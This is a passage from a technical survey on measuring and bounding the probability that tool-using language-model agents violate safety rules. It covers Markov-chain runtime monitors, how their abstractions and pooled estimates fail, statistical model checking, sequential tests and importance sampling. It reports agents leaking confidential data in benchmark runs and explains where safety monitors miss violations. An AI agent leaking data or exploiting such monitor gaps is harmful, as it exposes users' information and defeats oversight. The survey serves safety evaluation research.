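The strictest stop setting prevented 94% of unsafe outcomes but also 82% of task completions. Warning the agent at the same threshold worked much better, preventing 65% of unsafe outcomes and only a fifth of completions. Dantas and colleagues cite the 65% figure to support their conclusion that runtime monitoring is the most mature way to enforce safety, but the figure comes from a single study.

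These results measure the effect of the interventions, not the accuracy of the predicted probabilities. To test the probabilities, an evaluator would let the agent run without intervening and check, for example, whether about 30% of runs with a predicted risk of 30% became unsafe.

The stop settings allow a weaker check. If the chain is correct, at most $1-\theta$ of runs can become unsafe, because the monitor would immediately stop any run that started with a higher risk. All four settings stayed within this limit. At a threshold of 0.9, for example, 2.6% of runs were unsafe and the limit was 10%. But the limits for the two lower thresholds are 70% and 50%, and the agent stayed within those even without a monitor.

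The driving tests used Apollo, which combines neural networks with human-written control logic. It contains no language model, so the tests are evidence about the method but not about language-model agents. ProbGuard warned of every violation in seven scenarios. At a threshold of 0.3 it raised no false alarms on safe runs, although in three scenarios the warning came less than a second before the violation. At 0.5 it flagged 75% of safe runs, and at 0.7 it flagged all of them. The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, came at 0.7, so it isn't evidence that the monitor can predict violations that early.

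Wang and colleagues describe the driving probabilities as well calibrated. In their example, a difficult left turn, a slow car's collision risk was 47.15% with no priority vehicle ahead and 56.78% with one. The increase makes sense, but they don't compare either figure with how often collisions happened. With 30 independent runs, the standard error of a proportion near 50% is about nine points, roughly the size of the difference.

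### SafetyDrift and its five risk levels

Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) applied the method to office and technical work in *SAFETYDRIFT*. They ran Claude Sonnet on 40 tasks in a simulated environment and recorded 357 runs with an average of 8.3 steps. At each step they tracked the most sensitive data the agent had read, the most powerful tool it had used and whether its actions could be undone. They used twelve rules to convert these facts into five risk levels. For example, an agent that has read credentials is at the "elevated" level, and one that has read sensitive data and then does something irreversible over the network is at the "violated" level.

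They estimated these probabilities from 285 of the runs:

| From | Safe | Mild | Elevated | Critical | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |
| Mild | 0 | 0.74 | 0.13 | under 0.01 | 0.13 |
| Elevated | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Critical | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| Violated | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

They conclude from this chain that every agent will eventually commit a violation if left unsupervised. But the table has no state for a run that ends safely, so runs can only end in a violation. Removing the safe ending from the email agent would have the same effect. The chance of an eventual leak from D would rise from 16.7% to 100%, because the remaining per-step probabilities would become 0.933 for staying in D and 0.067 for leaking. This error would also raise the chance of a leak from D within five steps from 13.9% to 29.2%.

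Dhodapkar and Pishori do note that real agents finish their tasks and stop, which is why they focus on the risk within five steps. Still, adding a safe ending to an unsmoothed chain learned from all 357 runs would reduce the probability of a violation from 100% to 52%, the share of runs in which one occurred. That average hides very different kinds of task:

| Task category | Runs | Runs with a violation |
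|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 |
| System administration | 90 | 4 |
| Code debugging | 67 | 2 |

They also fitted a separate chain for each category. In communication tasks, the chance of a violation within five steps was 85.1% from the mild level and 96.9% from the elevated level. They call these two levels points of no return. In the two technical categories, the chance was below 5% from every level. But every communication run ended in a violation, so the risk of an eventual violation was already 100% at the first step, and the risk level could show only how soon it would happen.

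Part of that 100% probably comes from how the runs are labeled. The rules check which tools the agent used but not what it sent, so an agent that removes all personal details from a summary before emailing it is still labeled "violated". Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that this may inflate the rate for communication tasks.

### A simpler rule that does as well

SafetyDrift's monitor has access to the task category and uses the chain for that category. On 72 test runs it detected 94.7% of violations, an average of 3.7 steps in advance, and flagged 11.8% of safe runs. A language model that judged each step separately detected 52.6% and flagged 38.2% of safe runs.

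A rule that ignored the agent's actions and flagged every communication and data-handling task would catch 180 of the 186 violations (96.8%) in the full set of 357 runs, with 20 false alarms among the 171 safe runs (11.7%). Dhodapkar and Pishori selected the test runs so that each category and outcome appeared in the same proportions as in the full set. On the 38 violating and 34 safe test runs, the rule should therefore catch about 36 violations (94.7%) and raise about 4 false alarms (11.8%), the same rates as the monitor's.

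The monitor may not have flagged exactly the same runs as the simple rule. But its scores are no evidence that the risk levels add any information beyond the task category, and the simple rule can warn before the first step. The monitor's advantage over the language-model judge also seems unlikely to have come from modeling how risk develops. The judge's input was only the current step, or the last three steps in a second version, while the monitor had information about which kinds of task nearly always led to a violation.

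### Testing the Markov assumption

The Markov assumption, that the next move depends only on the current state, may fail for summary states because they leave out most of the past.

A first-order model predicts the next state from the current one, and a second-order model also uses the state before it. Comparing them tests whether remembering more steps improves predictions. Dhodapkar and Pishori's statistical test rejected the first-order model at p < 0.001. The first-order model predicted 75.3% of next states correctly, compared with 81.6% for the second-order model and 83.6% for the third-order model. They kept the first-order model because a second-order monitor scored the same on the test runs. Equal scores would be expected if they depended mostly on the task category.

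Accuracy is a weak test here because most steps don't change the risk level. In every row of SafetyDrift's main table, the most probable next level is the current one, so a first-order model that always picks the most probable level always predicts "no change". Such a model could reach 75% accuracy without predicting any violations.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* uses a criterion that takes all the probabilities into account:

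$$\Delta_{\mathrm{AIC}} = -2(\ell_2-\ell_1) + 2(k_2-k_1).$$

Here $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ are the log-likelihoods, which measure how well each model fits the data, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ are the numbers of estimated probabilities in each model. A positive result favors the first-order model.

SafetyDrift's published log-likelihoods appear to be averages per step, −0.631 for the first-order model and −0.546 for the second-order model. If we count only the moves that occur in its table, the models have 8 and 17 free probabilities, respectively. Even if the averages cover only the 570 or so steps in the test runs, the Akaike information criterion (AIC) is about 79 lower for the second-order model, which favors it.

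*Measuring the Unmeasurable* also runs a second check, which fits the chain to half of the runs and compares the predicted number of steps to success with the actual numbers in the other half. The chain passed in all seven simulated agent systems, and its predicted success rate was within 5.3 percentage points of the actual rate at every number of steps. The check hasn't yet been applied to raw runs from τ-bench or SWE-bench, where the evaluator doesn't choose the process that generates the runs. For safety, the same check should compare the predicted and actual timing of violations.

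### Why a mild state looked riskier than a critical one

SafetyDrift's pooled chain gives a 46.3% chance of a violation within five steps from the mild level and 29.5% from the critical level, even though the critical level is more severe. Dhodapkar and Pishori attribute this to combining the task categories. Runs at the mild level came mostly from the riskier categories, while runs at the critical level came from all four. Within each category, they found that higher levels had higher risk.

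Invented numbers for two categories show how this happens:

| Level | Risk in communication tasks | Risk in technical tasks | Share of visits from communication tasks | Pooled risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 50% | 1% | 90% | 45.1% |
| Critical | 60% | 3% | 40% | 25.8% |

The critical level is riskier in both categories but looks safer in the pooled figures. A monitor using the pooled chain would interrupt harmless technical work at the mild level and let riskier communication work continue at the critical level.

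This also violates the Markov assumption, because the next move depends on the kind of task, which the risk level leaves out. Earlier steps help reveal the kind of task, so pooling may account for some of the improvement from longer memory.

Separate chains solve this problem but leave less data for each. In system administration, all the evidence of violations comes from four runs, and in code debugging, it comes from two. The finding that the risk there is below 5% is plausible, but the data can't show which risk level is the most dangerous.

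### Learning the model while the agent works

*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) updates the model while the agent runs. It records each tool call and its result, adjusts the transition frequencies and regularly sends the updated model to Storm. If a probability calculated by Storm crosses a limit, AgentGuard can alert a person or trigger an automatic response. Koohestani demonstrated it on RepairAgent, a bug-fixing agent with 14 tools. A developer defines the model's states by hand, such as "understand the bug" and "try to fix the bug".

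The model is an MDP rather than a Markov chain because it assigns probabilities to the results of tool calls but not to the choice of tool. For example, after forming a hypothesis, RepairAgent might search the code 75% of the time and look for similar function calls 25% of the time. A Markov chain would use those frequencies. The MDP leaves them out, so `Pmax` and `Pmin` give the range over every possible way of choosing tools, which may be much wider than the agent's actual behavior would produce. The paper is a proof of concept and doesn't test whether the probabilities are accurate.

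Defining states by hand takes work, which a developer may have to redo when the agent changes. *TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) instead builds a decision tree from the logs. At each branch, the program picks the predicate, such as "has written at least one file", that best predicts the agent's next tool call. Each leaf of the tree becomes a state.

The predicates that best predict the next tool may not be the ones that matter for safety. For example, whether a file contains customer data may not affect which tool the agent calls next, but it may determine whether that call is a leak. In a test with 1,000 normal runs of a file-handling agent and 1,000 abnormal ones, the system detected unusual run lengths and unusual mixes of reading and writing, but it raised many false alarms about the mix. Koohestani and colleagues think some states were too general. They plan to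 split such states automatically but haven't built this yet.

The system can also warn when `Pmin=?[F failure]` is too high. `Pmin` is the chance of failure if the agent makes the best possible tool choices, so it can be near zero for an agent that usually chooses badly. A safety limit on `Pmax=?[F failure]` is more cautious because it assumes the worst possible choices.

### Errors that more runs cannot fix

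ProbGuard's guarantee assumes that the summary states form a true Markov chain, and it limits only the error from having too few runs. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't cover errors from a bad abstraction (the map from detailed states to summary states).

Suppose an evaluator makes this error with the email agent by merging state S, in which the agent has read nothing confidential, with state D, in which it has. With unlimited data, each step from the merged state would have a 2% chance of a leak, a 16% chance of ending safely and an 82% chance of continuing.

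| Question | Original chain | Merged chain |
|---|---|---|
| Leak at any time, from the start | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| Leak within five steps, from the start | 5.2% | 7.0% |
| Leak at the next step, from the start | 0% | 2% |
| Leak at any time, after reading confidential data | 16.7% | 11.1% |

The first row matches, as it must for a chain based on raw counts. The other three are wrong, and a million more runs would make them more precise without correcting them. A monitor that stops the agent when the risk exceeds 15% would work with the original chain but never act with the merged one.

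ProbGuard's standard procedure can produce this kind of merged state because it takes its predicates from the safety rule. For the rule "never send confidential data outside", the only predicate might be whether the agent has sent such data outside. The engineer has to add predicates for what comes before a leak, such as whether the agent has confidential data in its context.

The stove example has a similar gap. Its time predicate shows only whether the ten minutes have passed, so being away from the kitchen for one minute or for nine is the same state, although nine minutes is much closer to a violation. A countdown would separate them, but each state would then have fewer recorded moves.

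## Estimating the probability by sampling complete runs

An evaluator can avoid badly chosen summary states by counting how many complete runs contain a violation. Statistical model checking adds error bounds to this count. The evaluator can use them to decide how many runs to collect and to estimate how far the true probability may be from the observed share of runs with a violation.

### Each run as a yes-or-no trial

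In 2002, Håkan Younes and Reid Simmons proposed checking probabilistic requirements by acceptance sampling, which factories use to accept or reject a batch of goods after inspecting part of it. The method decides whether a probability is above or below a limit. In 2004, Thomas Hérault and colleagues instead estimated the probability itself from random runs. *Statistical Model Checking* (Legay and Delahaye, 2010) surveys Younes and Simmons's approach and the work that grew out of it.

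Both approaches treat each run as a toss of the same biased coin. A run contains a violation with unknown probability $p$, and the observed share $\hat p$ of runs with a violation estimates it. The evaluator has to be able to run the system but doesn't need to know the agent's inner states. As Legay and Delahaye point out, the system doesn't need to have the Markov property, so an agent may use its whole history at every step.

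The runs must, however, be independent and come from one deployment configuration. An evaluator who doesn't reset the database between runs breaks independence, and a provider who updates the model halfway through changes the configuration. The evaluator must also be able to judge each run within some step limit. Without a limit, the evaluator needs extra information, such as a lower bound on the probability of any possible move, according to *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019).

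If an attacker writes some of the emails, the result applies only to that attacker's way of writing them. The formulas below also assume correct labels.

### How many runs a given precision takes

Hoeffding's inequality limits how often the average of $n$ independent yes-or-no trials is far from the true probability:

$$\Pr(|\hat p - p| \ge \varepsilon) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

To keep this chance at or below $\delta$, set the right-hand side to at most $\delta$ and solve for $n$:

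$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

At 95% confidence ($\delta = 0.05$), keeping the error to at most ten percentage points takes 185 runs, the same number as in ProbGuard's weaker guarantee. Keeping it to at most one point takes 18,445, about 100 times as many, because the error is squared in the bound. Raising the confidence to 99% has a much smaller effect, increasing the number of runs for one-point precision only to 26,492. *RECREG* (2026), a method for keeping reinforcement-learning agents safe during training, uses the same bound to decide how many simulated paths to draw from a learned model.

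The bound holds for every $p$, including 50%, where counts vary the most, so it calls for far more runs than necessary when violations are rare. If the true rate is near 1%, about 380 runs usually give an estimate within one percentage point. But an estimate of 1%, plus or minus one point, is little help in deciding whether an agent is safe enough. For small probabilities, an upper limit is usually more useful.

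### What a clean record rules out

Suppose $n$ runs contain no violation. If the true rate were $p$, the chance of such a record would be $(1-p)^n$. The evaluator can rule out $p$ and every higher rate, with confidence $1-\delta$, once this chance is at most $\delta$:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

| Rate to rule out | Clean runs needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
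| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

If $n$ runs are all clean, they rule out rates above about $3/n$. Hoeffding's inequality would require about 1.5 million runs for the second row, because it doesn't account for how little counts vary when $p$ is small.

The cost of 2,995 runs depends on the agent. In *AgentAssay*, Bhardwaj (2026) estimates that a complex run with a frontier model costs 5 to 15 dollars, so the full set would cost about 15,000 to 45,000 dollars. His own 7,605 test runs, on much simpler tasks, cost 227 dollars in total, or about three cents each.

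The 95% means that an agent with a violation rate of 1 in 1,000 or more would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It is easy to misread as the probability that this particular agent is safe. Many acceptable agents would also fail the test. An agent with a rate of 1 in 2,000, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 runs without a violation. To pass 95% of the time, an agent would need a rate of about 1 in 58,000. An evaluator who wants to allow for one violation can plan 4,742 runs instead, but has to choose that number before seeing the results.

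A set of trials with no unsafe outcome also supports a claim only about trials of the same kind. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tests for dangerous abilities in which the evaluator starts the agent from prepared states along a long task. For four milestones with ten failed attempts at each, it calculates how many attempts the agent could make before its chance of finishing the whole task might exceed 1%. At 97.5% confidence, the answer is 169 attempts if each failure sends the agent back to the start, but only 10 if it keeps its progress. Both figures assume that success is no more likely in deployment than from the prepared states, which the test doesn't check. Complete runs don't require that assumption, but they reach the later milestones less often.

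### Exact intervals for a few violations

If some runs contain violations, the textbook interval is $\hat p$ plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using it with fewer than a few hundred data points, and it can be unreliable with more if violations are rare. If no run contains a violation, the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that the agent is certain to be safe.

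The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the binomial distribution directly. With $x$ violations in $n$ runs, its upper end is the rate $p_U$ at which a count of $x$ or fewer would have a probability of exactly $\delta/2$:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{x}\binom{n}{j}p_U^{\,j}(1-p_U)^{n-j} = \frac{\delta}{2}.$$

For a one-sided limit, $\delta$ replaces $\delta/2$, and with $x=0$ this becomes the clean-record formula. The Wilson interval is an approximation that behaves much better than the textbook one near zero. For 300 runs, the three 95% intervals are:

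| Method | No violations | Three violations |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0% to 0% | −0.1% to 2.1% |
| Wilson | 0% to 1.26% | 0.34% to 2.90% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0% to 1.22% | 0.21% to 2.89% |

*SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, reports Wilson intervals because they are tighter than Clopper–Pearson intervals and remain stable near 0 and 1. In this table they are tighter only at the lower end, which hardly matters for a safety limit. A one-sided Wilson limit is more of a problem because it would rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000 after 2,703 clean runs, yet an agent with exactly that rate would produce such a record 6.7% of the time, more than the 5% that a 95% limit allows. Wilson intervals are reasonable for describing results, but Clopper–Pearson is safer for certifying that an agent meets a limit because its coverage never falls below the stated level.

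### Deciding as the runs come in

Fixing the number of runs in advance wastes runs when the answer is clear early. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, published in 1945, lets the evaluator decide after each run whether to pass the agent, fail it or continue.

The evaluator first chooses two rates, for example 1% as acceptable and 2% as unacceptable. The gap between them is the indifference region, in which the evaluator doesn't mind which verdict the test gives. Without such a gap, no affordable number of runs could reliably separate an agent just below the limit from one just above it. After $m$ runs with $d$ violations, the test compares how well the two rates explain the results:

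$$\Lambda = d\,\ln\frac{0.02}{0.01} + (m-d)\,\ln\frac{0.98}{0.99}.$$

Let $\alpha$ be the allowed chance of failing an agent at 1%, and $\beta$ the allowed chance of passing one at 2%. The agent passes when $\Lambda$ falls to $\ln\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}$ and fails when it rises to $\ln\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}$. With both errors at 5%, these boundaries are −2.944 and 2.944. (Anyone implementing the test from Legay and Delahaye's survey should note that it prints the two verdicts the wrong way round.)

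Each clean run lowers $\Lambda$ by about 0.0102, so an agent with no violations passes after 291 runs. A violation raises $\Lambda$ by 0.693, which cancels about 68 clean runs, so an agent with one violation passes after 360 runs. Five violations within the first 56 runs are enough to fail it. The average length of the test depends on the true rate:

| True violation rate | Average number of runs |
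|---|---|
| 0% | 291 |
| 1% | about 850 |
| 1.4% | about 1,230 |
| 2% | about 680 |

A fixed-length test with the same error rates needs nearly 1,600 runs. The sequential test needs the most runs on average when the true probability is in the indifference region, where the evidence favors neither rate, and an individual test there can take many more runs than that average.

A pass is evidence against a rate of 2% or more, but it doesn't establish that the rate is below 1%, because an agent at 1.4% can also pass. If the only aim were to rule out 2%, 149 clean runs would be enough, but a rule that required them would fail an agent at 1% about 78% of the time. The sequential test needs more runs to pass an agent that has had no unsafe ones because it also limits how often agents at the acceptable rate fail.

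Das and Prabhakar (2022), in *Bayesian Statistical Model Checking for Multi-agent Systems using HyperPCTL\**, instead use a Bayesian test, which starts from a prior distribution over the possible rates. For simple requirements, the test doesn't have to assume that the true rate lies outside the indifference region. It also took fewer samples than Wald's test in their experiments with robots moving on a grid. A drawback is that someone has to choose the prior, although the choice had only a minor effect on verification time in those experiments.

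### Why repeated looks at an ordinary interval fail

Wald's boundaries account for checking the results after every run, whereas an ordinary confidence interval is valid only if the results are checked once, after a number of runs fixed in advance.

Suppose an evaluator wants to show that a rate is below 1%, recalculates the one-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson limit after every run, and stops and passes the agent as soon as the limit falls below 1%. The limit first does so at run 299 if there have been no violations, at run 473 with one, at 628 with two, at 773 with three and at 913 with four. An agent whose true rate is exactly 1% has a 5% chance of passing at run 299, but about a 12% chance of passing at one of the five points, because a low enough violation count at any of them ends the test. If the evaluator could continue forever, the agent would be certain to pass eventually.

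*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that are all correct at once with the stated confidence. A simple version in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) divides the allowed error $\delta$ among all possible looks. The look after run $n$ gets $\delta_n = 6\delta/(\pi^2n^2)$, and these shares add up to $\delta$. The interval is then $\hat p \pm b_n$, with

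$$b_n = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_n)}{2n}}.$$

After 185 runs the margin is 19.9 percentage points instead of 10, and reaching 10 takes 889 runs. More refined constructions give narrower margins, but all of them are still wider than the margin for a fixed number of runs, because they allow stopping at any time.

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, a Bayesian program from the UK AI Security Institute that stops testing an item or a group of items once its credible interval is narrow enough. In nine validation settings, it would have saved 57% to 97% of the trials with little change in the scores. The example threshold is an interval five points wide, which is far too coarse for a violation rate of 1 in 1,000. When the score is below 1%, the program by default multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the threshold, so that it doesn't stop before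 a rare success appears. For a safety test, the evaluator should therefore score violations as 1 and safe runs as 0, because with the opposite coding a very safe agent scores near 100% and the adjustment doesn't apply.

### Many runs on few tasks

The formulas so far assume that each run uses a new task drawn from the task distribution. Benchmarks often run each task several times instead, and these repeats add less information about other tasks than new tasks would.

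Suppose an evaluator draws $T$ tasks and runs each one $R$ times. As before, $p(t)$ is the probability of a violation on task $t$. Let $\sigma_b^2$ be the variance of $p(t)$ between tasks and $\mu_w$ the average of $p(t)(1-p(t))$, which measures how much repeated runs of one task vary. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, give the variance of the overall estimate as

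$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{1}{T}\left(\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\mu_w}{R}\right) = \frac{p(1-p)}{TR}\,\bigl[1+(R-1)\rho\bigr], \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2+\mu_w}.$$

In the second form, the fraction in front is the variance for $TR$ independent runs, and the bracket is the factor by which repeating tasks increases it. The intraclass correlation $\rho$ is 0 if every task is equally risky and 1 if each task is either always safe or always unsafe.

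The two agents that leak in 1% of runs are the extreme cases. On 200 tasks with ten runs each, the standard error is 0.22 percentage points for the agent with a 1% chance of leaking on every task. For the agent that always leaks on one task in a hundred, it is 0.70 points, which is what a single run per task would give.

Real agents fall in between. A pilot for *ClawsBench* (2026), a benchmark of office agents in simulated workspaces, found $\rho = 0.48$. At that value, 1,000 runs on 100 tasks give about as much information as 188 independent runs. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* reports values between 0.304 and 0.774 for correct answers on GAIA, a set of questions that require reasoning and tools. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent attempted 128 tasks eight times each. It never solved 83 of them and always solved 10, so only 35 tasks had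 mixed results. The GAIA and coding results measure success. For rare violations $\rho$ could be quite different, and two or three violations in a pilot are too few to estimate it well.

To get a correct standard error for new tasks, the evaluator can work out the violation rate $\hat p_t$ for each task and treat these rates as the data. With equal numbers of runs per task, the clustered formula in Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, becomes, almost exactly,

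$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{T}\sqrt{\sum_t(\hat p_t-\hat p)^2}.$$

Miller found that clustering of related questions in question-and-answer benchmarks could make the standard error three times as large as the simple calculation gave. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* addresses this problem and correctly separates the two kinds of variance, but its confidence interval formula wrongly treats all runs as independent.

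Several agent safety benchmarks now compute confidence intervals with a bootstrap that resamples whole tasks or scenarios, which keeps related runs together. ClawsBench does this for its rate of unsafe actions, *AgentS4D* (2026) resamples 76 source tasks, and *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) resamples 97 scenarios. The method can't produce a useful interval when no violations were observed, because every resample will also contain none.

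A clean record is much weaker evidence when runs are clustered by task. Suppose an agent completes 300 tasks ten times each without a violation. If the claim concerns only those 300 tasks, the 3,000 runs rule out an average rate of 1 in 1,000. For the wider population of tasks, they may rule out only 1 in 100. If an agent always fails on one task in a hundred, there is a 4.9% chance that the 300 tasks include none that it fails, and running each task ten times doesn't change that chance. Without evidence that risk is spread evenly across tasks, the safe choice is to use the number of tasks, rather than the number of runs, in the clean-record formula.

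Tasks can be related as well. If all 300 come from five companies' workflows, the evaluator has sampled only five workplaces. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) notes that clustered standard errors are too small when there are few clusters, and proposes using earlier evaluations to estimate the variation between sources.

### Dividing a budget between tasks and repeats

If new tasks cost nothing, one run per task is best for estimating the overall rate. But a good agent task needs a working environment, a policy and a reliable check, and building these can cost more than many runs. Let $c_p$ be the cost of a new task and $c_g$ the cost of one run, so the total budget is $T(c_p+Rc_g)$. For a fixed budget, the variance is proportional to

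$$\left(\sigma_b^2+\frac{\mu_w}{R}\right)(c_p+Rc_g).$$

Multiplying this out leaves two terms that depend on $R$: $\sigma_b^2c_gR$, which grows with more repeats, and $\mu_wc_p/R$, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives Zhou and colleagues' rule:

$$R^* = \sqrt{\frac{\mu_w\,c_p}{\sigma_b^2\,c_g}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}\cdot\frac{c_p}{c_g}}.$$

With $\rho=0.48$ and a task that costs as much as 20 runs, about five runs per task is best. A budget equal to the cost of 2,000 runs then covers 80 tasks. The exact choice isn't critical, since the standard error would be about 20% larger with one run on each of 95 tasks and about 18% larger with 20 runs on each of 50 tasks.

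Repeating each task, even infinitely many times, would reduce the variance by at most a factor of $1/\rho$ compared with running it once. In Zhou and colleagues' test of 16 models on 99 coding problems, the median of this factor was 1.34, which narrows an interval by 14%. The models gave single answers at a low temperature, so agents with longer and more varied runs may gain more from repeats.

The advice of Bjarnason and colleagues to run each task several times suits a different question, where the evaluator cares only about a fixed list of tasks, perhaps to see whether an update made the agent worse on them. In that case $\sigma_b^2$ drops out and the variance is $\mu_w/(TR)$, so doubling the repeats halves it. Zhou and colleagues found that intervals from pooled runs were about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the fixed list.

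Repeated runs also show which tasks are unreliable, though it takes many to show that a single task is reliably safe. *V$^3$AST-Bench* (2026) tests coding agents under attack four times on each combination of task and software setup, and cautions that four runs without a compromise don't establish that the agent is always safe. With 95% confidence, four such runs rule out only compromise rates above 53% for that combination.

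Miller advises against lowering the temperature as a way to reduce noise without adding runs, because the evaluator would then measure a different configuration. Lowering the temperature can also turn variation between runs into variation between tasks. In his example of true-or-false questions, setting the temperature to 0 triples the part of the variance that repeated runs can't remove.

### How far researchers have applied this to agents

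As of December 2026, no published study appears to use a statistical model checker to bound the probability that a tool-using agent breaks a temporal safety rule during a complete task. AgentLTL and similar monitors check rules on complete runs, and benchmarks such as ClawsBench separately report intervals for unsafe behavior.

The closest work is *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh, 2025). In each trial, an agent picks a tool from a list in ten rounds, while a generator adds misleading tools and adapts them to the agent's previous choice. The trial succeeds only if the agent picks a suitable tool in all ten rounds. This requirement is a bounded safety property, and each trial yields one yes-or-no result however strongly the rounds depend on one another. Each trial also draws a new user request and a new sequence of tools, so the trials count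 as independent draws from the chosen distribution.

Yeon and colleagues used 1,000 trials to calculate a one-sided Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the success rate of an agent built on Llama 3.1 8B. In the two hardest tests, the agent stayed correct in at most about 20% of ten-round trials, with 95% confidence. An upper limit on success can show that an agent is fragile, but certifying it as safe would take a lower limit, which could come from the same kind of data. The tests also cover only the choice of a tool. The added tools have names and descriptions but no working code, so a wrong choice never leads to an actual leak or deletion.

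Bhardwaj's AgentAssay runs whole agent workflows and applies Wald's sequential test to them, but it measures whether the agent's output is acceptable, not whether the run was safe. The same statistics would work if "acceptable output" were replaced with "no violation in the run". The verdict is pass, fail or inconclusive, depending on where the confidence interval lies relative to a threshold. Across three scenarios and five models, the sequential test reportedly cut the number of trials by 78%. The paper's theory is less careful than its experiments suggest, since one example gives an average of 34 trials to reach a verdict on an agent that has become worse, while the formula gives about 54. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses Clopper–Pearson intervals for safety itself, but only for a model's reply to a single prompt.

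*Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues, 2026) connects an established statistical model checker, MultiVeStA, to a language model that calls tools. The study used a classic simulation of housing segregation, in which residents move if too few of their neighbors are like them. One resident used a language model to classify its neighbors, and all the others followed the usual fixed rule. MultiVeStA estimated the average share of satisfied residents at each of 60 steps, with 95% intervals at most 0.1 wide. This statistic describes the population and does not measure safety. The language model made no detectable difference to it, which is unsurprising because only one of roughly 320 residents used the model.

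The study is more informative about running time. Twenty simulations were enough for the required precision, with or without the language model. They took about 2 seconds without it and 8,917 seconds with it, because each simulation made 61 calls to the model at about 7.3 seconds per call. At that speed, the 2,995 clean runs needed to rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000 would take more than 15 days if run one after another. The runs are independent, so more hardware could shorten the wait by running them in parallel, but the same number of runs would still be needed.

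## Finding and measuring rare unsafe runs

A widely used agent can cause serious harm even if its violation rate is far below 1 in 1,000. If it handles a million tasks a day and leaks data in one out of 100,000, it will leak data about ten times a day. Yet an evaluator who tests 10,000 runs has about a 90% chance of seeing no leaks.

### Why plain sampling fails

For $n$ independent runs and a true probability $p$, the standard error of the observed rate, as a fraction of $p$, is

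$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}}.$$

Reducing the relative standard error of the estimate to 10% takes about $100/p$ runs, where $p$ is the probability of reaching an unsafe state. That is 10 million runs for a probability of 1 in 100,000. For 1 in a billion, it is about $10^{11}$ runs (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, 2026). With far fewer runs, the estimate is almost always zero.

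Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much a small sample can miss. They gave five models 313 harmful requests and compared one greedy response per request with 10,000 randomly sampled ones. Llama-3.1-8B's greedy response was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but 74.0% of all requests drew at least one harmful response in 10,000 samples. For Olmo-3-7B the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. Some of the increase may come from labeling errors. If a judge wrongly flagged an average of one in 10,000 harmless responses, it would flag at least one response for about 63% of requests even if every response were harmless.

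In 2024, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton estimated how often random inputs would make a particular rare token a small language model's most probable next token. In 2025, Erik Jones and colleagues estimated the chance of a harmful response separately for many requests, then extrapolated from the riskiest ones to a much larger set. Most of the 2026 methods instead keep the request fixed and estimate how often the model's random responses contain the rare event, which is closer to the case of an agent repeating a task. Angell and colleagues also replace the hand-made measures of risk in the forecasting work with direct estimates for each request.

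### Importance sampling

Importance sampling runs a changed agent that behaves unsafely more often, then corrects for the change. Let $P(\sigma)$ be the probability of run $\sigma$ for the original agent and $Q(\sigma)$ its probability for the changed one. Let $V(\sigma)$ be 1 if the run is unsafe and 0 otherwise. Multiplying and dividing by $Q(\sigma)$ gives

$$p = \sum_\sigma P(\sigma)V(\sigma) = \sum_\sigma Q(\sigma)\,\frac{P(\sigma)}{Q(\sigma)}\,V(\sigma).$$

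The last expression is an average over runs of the changed agent, so the evaluator can estimate it from $n$ such runs:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(\sigma_i)V(\sigma_i), \qquad w(\sigma)=\frac{P(\sigma)}{Q(\sigma)}.$$

The estimate is correct on average as long as the changed agent can also produce every unsafe run that the original agent can.

For an agent with tools, the probability of a run includes the environment's responses as well as the model's. If both agents work in the same environment, the environment's probabilities appear in both $P$ and $Q$ and cancel out. In the notation of the agent loop, the weight is then

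$$w(\sigma)=\prod_k \frac{P(G_k\mid C_k)}{Q(G_k\mid C_k)}.$$

The evaluator therefore needs to know how probable each response was for both models, but not how probable each tool result was.

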